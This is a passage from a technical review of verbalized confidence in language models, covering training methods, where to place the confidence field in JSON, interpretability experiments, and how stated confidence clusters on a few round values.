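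The training problems were all mathematical, but calibration also improved on other subjects. For Qwen2.5-3B, ECE fell from 0.54 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.66 to 0.14 on factual questions, but only from 0.30 to 0.28 on programming. The starting values are for the untrained model, which was also prompted to give its confidence first. ECE also fell in all three subjects for the 1.5B and 7B versions and for Llama3-8B.

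Li and colleagues then compared the 7B model with two methods that need an answer first. In one of them, majority voting, the model answers repeatedly and its confidence is the share of answers that agree.

| Method | AUROC, maths | AUROC, code | AUROC, facts | Tokens before confidence is available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 1,685 to 9,549 |
| RLCR (after) | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 122 to 840 |
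| CoCA (before) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.70 | about 10 |

CoCA was better than RLCR on code and facts and worse on mathematics. The gap on mathematics comes largely from two sets of competition problems, AIME 2024 and 2025, which count as much in the average as the two larger sets. CoCA's AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.57, but the model solved only one of the 30 problems, so the figure depends on where that one correct answer ranked. On GSM8K the two methods tied at 0.66, and on MATH-500 RLCR led 0.91 to 0.86.

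A before-answer number can rank answers nearly as well as an after-answer one without contradicting the variance argument, because that argument concerns ideal numbers and RLCR's number was not ideal. Much of the AUROC on a mixed set of questions also comes from separating easy questions from hard ones, which a model can do without seeing its answer.

### Training both numbers in one reply

In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues' method, the model gives one confidence number before its reasoning and another after its answer, each in its own tags. Training compares the first number with the model's success rate over 32 attempts at the question, and the second with whether that particular answer was correct. The model also earns rewards for answering correctly and for following the format, and all the rewards have equal weight.

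Training everything at once failed. All attempts at a question share one success rate, and the model tended to write nearly the same first number in each attempt. The reward for that number therefore hardly varied between attempts and had little influence compared with the other rewards, and the model ended up using only a handful of values. Finlay and colleagues solved this by training only the first number for the first 400 of 500 steps in the 7B model and the first 100 in the 30B model.

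*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related limit on confidence numbers given after the answer. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model already produces, so a model that never writes 0.4 can't learn when to use it. The paper proposes training the model on examples before reinforcement learning, to broaden the range of values it produces.

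On the 7B model, CALIBER had an ECE of 0.028 on mathematics, 52.5% lower than the 0.059 of the best single-number method. It also had the best Brier score and AUROC. These figures, like all the main results for CALIBER, are for the confidence number given after the answer.

The improvement also held on questions unlike the training problems. ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.093 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and from 0.121 to 0.082 on TriviaQA. On SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of the answers right, ECE fell from 0.464 to 0.296.

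The 30B results were weaker. On mathematics, CALIBER's ECE was 0.022 against 0.023 for the best alternative, while RLCR had a better Brier score (0.110 against 0.115) and a slightly better AUROC (0.807 against 0.797). Finlay and colleagues used the same mathematics questions to choose which version of each model to report and to test it, so such small differences mean little. CALIBER still had a much lower ECE on GPQA (0.025 against 0.090), but a slightly higher one on SimpleQA (0.399 against 0.374).

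Because each reply contains both numbers, the averages for right and wrong answers show how much each number distinguishes them.

| Model and test set | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, mathematics | 0.785 / 0.626 | 0.835 / 0.545 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.641 / 0.514 | 0.813 / 0.540 |
| 7B, GPQA | 0.528 / 0.510 | 0.466 / 0.408 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 0.429 / 0.372 | 0.468 / 0.339 |
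| 30B, mathematics | 0.936 / 0.912 | 0.868 / 0.646 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 0.899 / 0.885 | 0.797 / 0.525 |
| 30B, GPQA | 0.890 / 0.888 | 0.648 / 0.504 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 0.878 / 0.876 | 0.534 / 0.443 |

The 30B model's first number is close to useless. It is about 0.88 on SimpleQA, where the model gets 5% of the answers right, and it barely differs between right and wrong answers on any of the four sets. The 7B model's first number is much better on mathematics, where it averages 0.75 over all answers, close to the model's accuracy of 78%. This may be because the 7B model was trained longer on that number.

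The confidence a model reports after answering can draw on difficulties it met while working. In one example, the 7B model had to find how many people each person infects per round if a total of 196 have flu after two rounds. It first gave itself a 0.80 chance of solving the problem, then set up the wrong equation and found no whole-number solution. It answered 14 anyway and lowered its confidence to 0.30.

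Finlay and colleagues also swapped the targets, so that the first number was trained to predict whether the single answer was correct and the second to predict the success rate. On mathematics, this made almost no difference to the 7B model's ECE but raised the 30B model's from 0.022 to 0.087. On the other three sets, the original arrangement had the lower ECE for both models. The swapped run used 400 steps of initial training followed by 100 of joint training, which matches CALIBER's schedule only for the 7B model, so some of the difference at 30B may come from the schedule.

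### The same target in two positions

Two baselines in the CALIBER paper come closer to testing the effect of position. CoCA-lite writes its confidence before reasoning and COREA-lite writes it after answering, but both learn to match the success rate over the 32 attempts. They started from the same model and used the same data and training algorithm.

| Test set | Model | Brier before | Brier after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
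|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| | 30B | 0.143 | 0.114 | 0.508 | 0.787 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 0.235 | 0.177 | 0.606 | 0.840 |
| | 30B | 0.269 | 0.197 | 0.495 | 0.868 |
| GPQA | 7B | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.553 | 0.622 |
| | 30B | 0.273 | 0.212 | 0.571 | 0.733 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 0.503 | 0.311 | 0.557 | 0.657 |
| | 30B | 0.618 | 0.295 | 0.487 | 0.683 |

The after-answer number was better on both measures in all eight comparisons. Judged by ECE alone, the before-answer number was better on mathematics in both models. For the 30B model, the before-answer number had an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508, which is what a model would get by writing roughly its average accuracy every time.

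Seeing the answer helps even when the target is the success rate over all attempts at the question, probably because an attempt gives the model evidence about that rate that it didn't have beforehand. If the reasoning went smoothly, other attempts probably succeeded too.

These results probably exaggerate the effect of position. CoCA-lite lacks the separate credit for confidence and answer tokens that the full CoCA uses, and its confidence values fell into only one or two bins on some test sets. CALIBER needed its initial training stage to avoid the same collapse. The full CoCA reached an AUROC of about 0.7 in all three subjects, although with a different 7B model and different test sets. The comparison shows that confidence stated before the answer is harder to train, but not how much of the remaining difference would persist with better training.

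### Whether asking for confidence changes the answer

A confidence key could improve answers by prompting the model to reflect, or worsen them by adding another task. The best evidence from JSON for current large models is Chatterjee's test on crossword clues, which compared the same format with and without the confidence object. Accuracy with the object was 0.32 points higher for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 points higher for Claude Fable 5.

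Those differences correspond to one clue per model. Among the clues that each model completed under both versions, three of Gemini's 311 answers and seven of Claude's 370 changed between right and wrong. Both models solved nearly all the clues they completed, which left little room for improvement. The two versions also ran in separate sessions.

Chatterjee also tried a format whose only key was the answer. Accuracy on completed clues was 3.94 points lower than with the full format for Gemini and 2.13 points lower for Claude, although the difference for Claude could be chance. Since removing the confidence object alone made almost no difference, the loss probably came from removing the explanation. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, dropping the request for confidence also left accuracy unchanged.

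Smaller models may be more sensitive. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for accuracy alone. They report results both when the models had to state a confidence first and when other methods supplied the confidence.

| Model | Subject | Accuracy with stated confidence | Accuracy with confidence from another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Maths | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| | Code | 39.0% | 57.2% |
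| | Facts | 16.8% | 19.8% |
| 3B | Maths | 42.9% | 46.5% |
| | Code | 34.6% | 69.0% |
| | Facts | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| 7B | Maths | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| | Code | 76.1% | 76.6% |
| | Facts | 30.7% | 31.4% |

Asking for a confidence number barely affected the 7B model, but the two smaller models did worse in every subject. Li and colleagues don't explain the difference. The 3B model scored 20.1% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, when it stated its confidence and 70.7% when it didn't. Before this training, it scored 66.5% while stating its confidence. The request is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop, and the training may have made the model worse at handling an unfamiliar format.

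Rewarding the confidence number can reduce accuracy. CoCA was less accurate than models trained for accuracy alone, without a stated number, in eight of nine comparisons. The loss was usually between one and three points, but ten for the 1.5B model on code. CALIBER lost 0.9 points on mathematics at 7B and 1.6 at 30B. All the models in the CALIBER comparison wrote a confidence number, so these losses measure the effect of training the number rather than of asking for it.

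RLCR lost little accuracy on mathematics, but its 30B version scored 42.8% on GPQA, compared with 59.9% for the model trained only for accuracy. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues with the same reward, accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to swap the confidence and answer keys of one JSON object, hold everything else fixed and measure how well the number predicts correctness. Kale used separate prompts, the training studies used tags, and Chatterjee's test of key order measured only the accuracy of the answers. The missing experiment would compare replies such as these:

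```json
{"answer": "Danube", "confidence": 0.95}
```

```json
{"confidence": 0.95, "answer": "Danube"}
```

The confidence-first and answer-first versions would need the same key names, descriptions and required fields, and the experimenter would have to check the order of the fields in the raw text. A plain-text control would be unsuitable because, as *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) found, asking for JSON narrows the range of answers that models give, even without constrained decoding.

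Swapping the order of the confidence and answer fields can change the answers as well as the confidence numbers, so a third version should contain only the answer field. The experimenter should also collect perhaps 20 replies per question in each version to measure the success rate, which the confidence given before the answer should match.

Repeated replies would also show whether an early number influences the answer. Suppose the model, with reasoning switched off, writes 0.3 in some replies to a question and 0.9 in others. Everything before the number is identical, so if the replies with 0.9 are right more often, the number must have affected the answer. This inference fails with hidden reasoning, because the reasoning could have produced both the number and the answer. The experiment is still worth repeating with reasoning on, since many applications run that way and key order should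 matter less there.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 first return an answer and a confidence in one JSON reply. The experiment then keeps that answer fixed and asks for confidence again, using two prompts with the same meaning but different wording. Any change in the number must then come from how the model was asked or from random variation.

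That study also shows why the experiment has to be large. The models answered 90 and 91 of the 99 usable TriviaQA questions correctly, so AUROC would depend on nine or eight wrong answers. Automatic grading originally marked four more of DeepSeek's answers and three more of Claude's as wrong.

With 90 right and nine wrong answers and a true AUROC of 0.75, the standard Hanley–McNeil approximation gives a 95% margin of about ±0.14. For a model that is right 80% of the time, the margin on the difference in AUROC between two independent sets of 1,000 questions is about ±0.05, falling to about ±0.02 with 5,000 questions in each set. Using the same questions in both versions would narrow the margins on the difference somewhat. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.03, the size Kale found for open models on mathematics, would therefore take several thousand questions.

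*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) found that the choice of measure can change which of two confidence signals looks better, even when the answers are identical, so experimenters should choose their measures before seeing the results.

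## Experiments inside models on whether the number depends on the answer

Placing the confidence field after the answer has an advantage only if the model uses the answer when it writes the number. Researchers have tested this by altering a model's activations, and by replacing the answer while keeping the rest of the text the same. Their results seem to conflict. One group traced the number back to the answer's tokens, while another found that the number hardly changes when the answer changes. All of these experiments used plain-text prompts, not JSON.

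### Tracing the number back to the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues studied Google's Gemma 3 27B, mainly on TriviaQA. The model first answered each question. A second prompt then repeated the question and answer, followed by a line break, instructions for rating the answer and a final colon. The model wrote its confidence after the colon. Most experiments used ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", and others used numbers. With the classes, ECE was 0.12 and AUROC was 0.71.

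Gemma 3 27B processes each token in 62 successive layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention carries information to a token from earlier tokens, but not from later ones. At the newline right after the answer, the model has therefore processed the answer but not the request for a rating. If a confidence signal is present at that point, the model computed it before processing the request.

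*Steering* adds a fixed pattern to the activations at one token in one layer. For their pattern, Kumaran and colleagues used the difference between the average activations for the 25 answers with the highest confidence and the 25 with the lowest, all correct. Adding this pattern at the newline raised the stated confidence and subtracting it lowered the confidence, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. The effect at the final colon peaked in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the newline had no effect.

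*Patching* corrupts the input and then restores the original activations in one place. When the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, the confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original activations in layer 25 alone recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence when done at the newline and none when done at the next token.

*Swapping* copies activations from one question to another. Replacing the newline's activations with those from a low-confidence question lowered the rating of a high-confidence answer, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised a low rating. These shifts were larger than those from swaps between questions with similar confidence, so the newline carries information about confidence, not just the wording of the answer.

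*Attention blocking* stops information from passing directly from one token to another. For this test, Kumaran and colleagues used a very short prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. They counted how often blocking changed the digit.

| Blocked connection | Changed digits |
|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% |
| Final colon reading the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
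| Final colon reading the newline | about 21% |
| Newline reading the answer | about 20% |

Attention from the newline to the answer mattered most in layers 22 to 28, and attention from the colon to the newline mattered most in layers 30 to 36. This order is consistent with a signal passing from the answer to the newline and later from the newline to the colon. The percentages are modest, and Kumaran and colleagues describe this as the main route but not the only one. With the longer prompt, blocking attention from the colon to the newline had no effect, probably because the signal could also travel through the instructions in between.

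The patching and swapping results also held in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. In Magistral, however, replacing the newline's activations with an average did not disrupt the rating. The reasoning text also carried the signal, most strongly at its last token.

### More than token probability, but not more accurate

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether the newline's activations only summarize the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of those probabilities, including their average, their minimum and the value for the first token, together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding the newline's activations explained a further 38%.

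The researchers also tried steering and patching at the token just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, but this did not affect the stated confidence. They conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, separately from the process that produced the answer.

The additional 38% is variance in stated confidence, though, not in correctness. Whatever else the model took into account, its stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

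### Replacing one answer with another

Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, kept the question fixed and changed the answer. They tested Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using up to 30 sampled answers for each TriviaQA question and the four given options for each question from MMLU and LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning. After each answer, they recorded the probability the model assigned to every possible confidence value, such as the digits 0 to 9.

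To compare two answers, they used the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two distributions of confidence values and $M$ is their average, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac12\sum_c P(c)\ln\frac{P(c)}{M(c)} + \frac12\sum_c Q(c)\ln\frac{Q(c)}{M(c)}.$$

The result is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2, about 0.693, for distributions with no overlap. For most pairs of answers it was close to 0, with a long tail of larger values. Seo and colleagues treat distributions as similar if the result is at most 0.1, and conclude that stated confidence is nearly independent of the answer.

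That threshold is generous. Suppose the model writes 9 with probability 0.9 and 5 with probability 0.1 after one answer, and with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 after another. The divergence is only 0.06, but the average digit falls from 8.6 to 7.4. A program with a cutoff at 8 would accept 90% of replies with the first answer and 60% with the second.

Some pairs of answers should also have similar confidence. Seo and colleagues chose answers that differed in content, whether or not either was correct, and two wrong answers should both get low confidence. With four options and one correct answer, three of the six possible pairs contain two wrong answers, and a perfect confidence field would show no divergence in those three.

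Other results in the paper are harder to dismiss. Across three models and three test sets, the AUROC of the untrained models' stated confidence was between 0.50 and 0.56. When the researchers replaced the answer with meaningless padding tokens, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B still gave mostly high confidence. The researchers also analyzed attention in Gemma and Llama and found that the confidence value drew less on the answer than on the question.

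Instructing the models to consider their own answer raised AUROC by at most 0.035, so putting a similar instruction in a JSON field's description would probably also have little effect.

### Training the number to depend on the answer

Seo and colleagues then trained the three models on TriviaQA questions that each model could answer. Each training example had a correct answer and a wrong one, both from the model itself. There were about 1,000 examples for Gemma and Llama and 2,000 for Mistral.

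Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_w$ be the average confidence the model would give to the right and the wrong answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training reduces the sum

$$\max(0,\;0.6-\mathrm{JSD}) + \max\bigl(0,\;1-(\mu_r-\mu_w)\bigr) + \bigl|1-(\mu_r+\mu_w)\bigr|,$$

along with a fourth term that preserves the model's ability to answer questions. The divergence term pushes the two confidence distributions apart, and the middle term makes the correct answer's number the higher one. The last term penalises a model that gives high numbers to both. With averages of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the last two terms are 0.9 and 0.7. With averages of 0.9 and 0.1 they fall to 0.2 and 0.

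| Model | Test set | ECE, untrained | ECE, trained | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | TriviaQA | 0.219 | 0.062 | 0.527 | 0.774 |
| | MMLU | 0.210 | 0.056 | 0.501 | 0.659 |
| | LogiQA | 0.391 | 0.119 | 0.509 | 0.578 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 0.169 | 0.104 | 0.562 | 0.770 |
| | MMLU | 0.269 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.692 |
| | LogiQA | 0.538 | 0.230 | 0.505 | 0.579 |
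| Mistral 7B | TriviaQA | 0.328 | 0.145 | 0.516 | 0.747 |
| | MMLU | 0.353 | 0.287 | 0.515 | 0.627 |
| | LogiQA | 0.518 | 0.356 | 0.521 | 0.593 |

The models were trained only on trivia questions, and AUROC improved least on logic questions. They expressed confidence as letters and single digits during training, but the benefit carried over to decimals between 0 and 1, which are common in JSON. With decimals, Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.275 to 0.062. Accuracy hardly changed. After training, replacing the answer with padding lowered the stated confidence.

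Seo and colleagues argue that ignoring the answer is a main cause of overconfidence. The improvement alone doesn't establish this, because the training also taught the models which answers should get high numbers. A version without the last two terms is a better test, because the divergence term doesn't specify which answer should get the higher number. Adding only that term still reduced Gemma's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.230 to 0.086.

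ConfTuner, an earlier method that trains the confidence values directly against correctness, can also produce such gains without training on pairs of answers. Its AUROC was higher than ADVICE's on all three test sets with Gemma and Mistral, but lower with Llama.

### Confidence and the decision to commit

A confidence number could depend heavily on the answer and still track something other than correctness. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model answered a question and rated its answer in a separate call. In a further call, it received the answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or respond "I don't know".

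Kumaran measured how well the confidence rating predicted that choice and how well it predicted correctness. Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the rating's AUROC was on average 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. For the calibrated token probability of the answer, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

If a model withheld every answer it had rated below 0.6, the rating would perfectly predict its choice to answer or withhold, even if it predicted correctness poorly. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the rating that token probability could explain and tested the remainder. In the four models that answered without reasoning, the remainder of the class rating predicted the choice with a median AUROC of 0.64, but correctness with a median of 0.49.

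Part of the stated confidence therefore correlates with the later choice but has no consistent relation to correctness. This part may reflect a separate readiness to commit, but overestimation could produce the same pattern, since a model that overestimates the chance that an answer is correct will probably both rate it highly and stand by it. Kumaran also notes that an inaccurate estimate of correctness is still a form of confidence. Either way, software that accepts answers above a cutoff has the same problem, because some of the variation in the number is unrelated to correctness.

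In Gemma 4, Kumaran trained simple classifiers on activations from two positions to predict correctness and the later choice.

| Position | AUROC for the later choice | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the question | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| First token after the answer | 0.94 | 0.66 |

The model hadn't yet been told about the choice at either position. The later position was better for predicting correctness, as expected if answers carry useful information. But the four answer options came between the two positions, so the model may have gained some of that information from reading them.

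### Four options that add up to 300%

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' experiment on answers in the model's own turn is also relevant to this dispute, because they asked for confidence in all four options of each question. Only one option was correct, so the four numbers should have added up to 100%. When the answers appeared in the model's own turn, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. The average was between 135% and 243% when the same answers appeared in the user's message.

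A model that gave each of four options 75% confidence would have confidences totaling 300% and an AUROC of 0.5. The real models varied their numbers, but the ranges for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily. Some wrong answers received almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's input but up to 60% when they appeared in the model's own turn.

The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. On GSM8K, average confidence, given as a percentage, was 10.1 points higher for answers in the model's own turn. On MMLU questions without listed options, the difference was 16.5 points.

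A developer could correct a uniform increase by remapping the numbers, but the increase can't be uniform near the top of the scale. A 20-point increase would move an answer from 70% to 90%, but an answer at 95% can rise by at most 5 points, so the two move closer together and may end up with the same number.

### How both findings can hold

Suppose a model gives the following numbers for three answers to the question about Vienna's river:

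| Answer | Stated confidence |
|---|---|
| Danube | 0.95 |
| Rhine | 0.92 |
| Mozart | 0.10 |

Suppose the confidence number changes a lot when the answer "Danube" is replaced with "Mozart", but hardly changes when it is replaced with "Rhine". The number then depends on the answer, but it barely helps to tell right from wrong if the model only ever answers "Danube" or "Rhine". Kumaran and colleagues replaced an answer with an average of other answers, which is more like the change from "Danube" to "Mozart". Seo and colleagues used answers sampled from a model, which are more like "Danube" and "Rhine".

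Measurements on real models show a similar pattern. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, correct answers received only 0.056 more confidence than plausible wrong ones, while answers of the wrong kind received an average confidence of 0.183.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Wired for Overconfidence*. They took questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B had answered wrongly, replaced the wrong answer with the correct one and asked for confidence again. The models' preference for high numbers fell sharply in some cases, rose in others and hardly changed in the rest. In further substitutions, the components that inflate confidence responded to the answer largely regardless of whether it was correct. Both models are small, but the results show that a confidence number can change with the answer and still move in the wrong direction.

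The steering and swapping experiments also don't show how much of the signal is about the answer and how much is about the question. They compare answers to different questions, some easier than others. The answer's tokens carry information from the question, so a signal that passes from them to the newline may partly reflect how hard the question is. A confidence field placed before the answer could also use that information.

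A model gets the theoretical gain from putting the confidence field after the answer only if its number distinguishes better answers to a question from worse ones. Seo and colleagues tested something close to this, so their results are more relevant to where to put the field. The results suggest that untrained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters miss most of the possible gain.

Larger models may do better, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed to on mathematics in Kale's comparison of confidence before and after the answer.

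One unresolved conflict is that erasing the answer pushed Gemma 3 27B to its lowest confidence class but left Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B mostly confident. The larger model may be better at detecting that the answer is missing. The erasure methods also differed, and an average of other answers may look more like a bad answer than padding does. The answer's position could matter too, since Kumaran and colleagues put it in the prompt, while Seo and colleagues had the answer and the confidence in the model's own reply. Running both kinds of erasure on the same model would help narrow down the explanation.

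### From a newline to a closing quotation mark

Applying these results to JSON requires an inference. In `{"answer": "Danube", "confidence": 0.95}`, a quotation mark and a comma follow the answer instead of a newline, and some tokenizers may combine them into one token. The first token after "Danube" seems the most likely place for the stored signal. Kumaran's results for Gemma 4 support this, because the first token after the answer was an end-of-turn marker and still carried a strong signal. The token's position therefore seems to matter more than the particular character.

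Only a few tokens separate the answer from the number in this reply, much as in the short prompt where Kumaran and colleagues found the direct route. Constrained decoding shouldn't remove the signal, because the model still computes activations for each token in the text.

In another respect, a JSON reply is closer to the experiments by Seo and colleagues, because the answer and the number are in the same reply. Their finding that the number depends only weakly on the answer, and the inflated confidence that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured, may therefore be a better guide to a single JSON reply than the Gemma 3 results.

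In Magistral, the last token of the reasoning carried roughly as much information about the confidence rating as the newline after the answer did. This supports the expectation that key order matters less when hidden reasoning comes before the JSON.

A developer who runs an open-weight model can test the dependence directly by supplying the start of the reply and letting the model write only the number:

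```text
{"answer": "Danube", "confidence":
{"answer": "Rhine", "confidence":
```

The wrong answers should come from the model's own mistakes, since absurd ones would make the confidence field look better than it is. If right and wrong answers get nearly the same numbers over a few hundred questions, moving the field after the answer will help little for that model and prompt.

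## How often stated confidence falls on a few round values

A model that uses only a few confidence values will often give the same value to right and wrong answers. Xiong, Hu and colleagues described this pattern early on in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023). They asked models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to state their confidence as a percentage, in plain text, after an answer. Most of the percentages were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, which reminded the researchers of how people talk about confidence.

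### Three numbers make up most replies

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tallied the confidence numbers that six newer models wrote. The questions came from MMLU (1,000 questions), GSM8K (1,319) and TruthfulQA (817), which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The prompt, again in plain text, asked for an answer and then a whole number from 0 (no confidence) to 100 (absolute certainty). The table gives averages over the three datasets.

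| Model | Commonest number | Its share of replies | Accuracy at that number | Accuracy overall | Share of the three commonest | Different numbers used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85% | 81% | 85.3% | 21 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 79% | 76% | 78.2% | 28 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 83% | 79% | 88.6% | 19 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 76% | 72% | 81.5% | 24 |
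| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 79% | 78% | 92.1% | 17 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 71% | 68% | 90.3% | 15 |

Depending on the model, three numbers accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of replies, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers. The most common number differs between models, so a cutoff chosen for one may not suit another. For example, a program that accepts only answers with a stated confidence of 95 or above would accept GPT-5.2's most common number but reject that of either LLaMA-4 model.

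Gemini was right in only 79% of the cases where it gave a confidence of 100, and GPT-5.2 was right in 85% of the cases where it gave 95. This is overconfidence, which is a separate fault from clustering. If Gemini had given 79 wherever it gave 100, those replies would have been well calibrated but just as clustered.

The comparison with overall accuracy matters more for software that filters answers. Answers with the most frequently stated confidence value were right only one to four percentage points more often than answers overall.

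This makes the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for Gemini hard to accept. Gemini got 22% of the questions wrong, and wrong answers marked 100 made up 0.684 × 0.21 = 14.4% of all replies. About 65% of its wrong answers therefore had the highest possible confidence, which a right answer can at best tie. Even if Gemini ranked all its other wrong answers below every right one, its AUROC could not exceed 0.57. Using the figures for each dataset separately raises that limit to at most 0.64. The reported figures can't all be right, which is a reason for caution about the comparisons between scales below.

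Dai and Wang also summarise the clustering as *entropy*,

$$H = \sum_i p_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of replies with number $i$. A model that used all 101 numbers equally often would have an entropy of log₂ 101 = 6.66 bits, and one that used two numbers equally often would have 1 bit. The reported values run from 0.95 bits for Gemini to 1.88 for LLaMA-4-Maverick, equivalent to using about two and four numbers equally often.

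Some of these values are too low to fit the shares in the table. Gemini wrote its commonest number in 68.4% of replies, the next two in 23.7% and all others in 7.9%. Treating these as three single values gives

$$0.684\log_2\frac{1}{0.684} + 0.237\log_2\frac{1}{0.237} + 0.079\log_2\frac{1}{0.079} = 1.16 \text{ bits}.$$

Splitting a group into its separate numbers can only increase the entropy, so an entropy of 0.95 is impossible. The values for both Qwen models are impossible for the same reason. Even the corrected minimum for Gemini is far below 6.66, so the conclusion that models leave most of the scale unused still holds.

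*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) also reports that stated confidence falls mostly on a few values. Models labelled short texts by sentiment, topic or relevance and gave their confidence as a percentage. On average over four datasets, the five most common values made up 92% of Qwen3-32B's confidence scores and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On one dataset of film reviews, Qwen used only eight different values. When the models reasoned first, the shares fell only to 89% and 90%, respectively.

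Across the six newer models that Dai and Wang tested, 88.7% to 96.5% of stated confidence values were multiples of five, and the models' most common values were all 90 or higher. Xiong and colleagues saw the same pattern in older models in 2023.

### Numbers in JSON and on a scale from 0 to 1

The closest thing to a count of confidence values in JSON fields comes from a finance paper, *Same Text, Different Numbers* (Boustanifar and Mansouri, 2026). In it, seven inexpensive models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, rated 1,946 earnings call transcripts on qualities such as sentiment and climate risk. Each prompt asked for one or more scores, then a confidence between 0 and 1, then a justification. Four of the eight prompts called this format JSON, and the others listed the fields without using the word.

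About 30% of the scores had a confidence of exactly 0.80, and more than four-fifths had a confidence between 0.70 and 0.95. Each model's median confidence was between 0.80 and 0.90.

This looks less extreme than the results on the 0–100 scale, but the figures combine seven models. If each model has a different most common value, the combined figures will look more varied than any single model's. The task also differs. A rating of a manager's tone has no agreed right answer, so a model might reasonably report less confidence in it than in a fact.

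Models can give confidence values in JSON that aren't multiples of five. Gemini 3.1 Pro's slowest crossword replies, which were in JSON, had a median confidence of 99, whereas its most common value in the plain-text experiment was 100. The questions also differed, so the format may not explain the difference. Nobody seems to have published counts of the values one model gives in both formats for the same questions.

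Yang, Tsai and Yamada (2024), in *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs*, compared confidence stated as percentages, decimals from 0 to 1, letters, and words such as "very high", all in plain text. Across 11 models and ten datasets, most models gave heavily concentrated scores. One prompt for decimals helped the larger models somewhat. It asked for the probability that the answer was correct, explained what to consider, and included five worked examples with confidences of 0.47, 0.89, 0.77, 0.24 and 0.08. With this prompt, the scores separated right from wrong answers slightly better, and expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 0.07.

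Models also sometimes copied a confidence value from the examples, and the smallest, Gemma 1.1 2B, did so often. Yang and colleagues discarded every reply that contained one of the example values. A developer whose prompt shows `"confidence": 0.95` as an example should therefore check how often the model returns that exact number.

### Whether a shorter scale helps

Dai and Wang repeated their experiment with five scales and added a seventh model, Llama-3-8B. They judged each scale by its metacognitive efficiency, a ratio whose ideal value is 1.

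| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 0–10 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| 0–20 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 0–50 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 0–100 | 0.92 | 0.76 |

The 0–20 scale performed best for every model. Its advantage over 0–100 ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5.2 to 0.08 for Llama-3-8B. For the six main models, accuracy varied by less than one percentage point between scales. On MMLU, GPT-5.2's advantage was still 0.03 at higher temperatures, when the prompt told the model to act as a careful forecaster, and when the prompt reversed the meaning of the two ends of the scale.

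The ratio of meta-$d'$ to $d'$ comes from research on human perception. $d'$ measures how well a person tells two kinds of stimulus apart, and meta-$d'$ measures how well their confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones. The ratio shows how much of the information behind the judgements is also reflected in the confidence ratings.

The formulas that Dai and Wang give don't support that reading:

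$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_1) - \Phi^{-1}(F_1), \qquad \text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H_2) - \Phi^{-1}(F_2)$$

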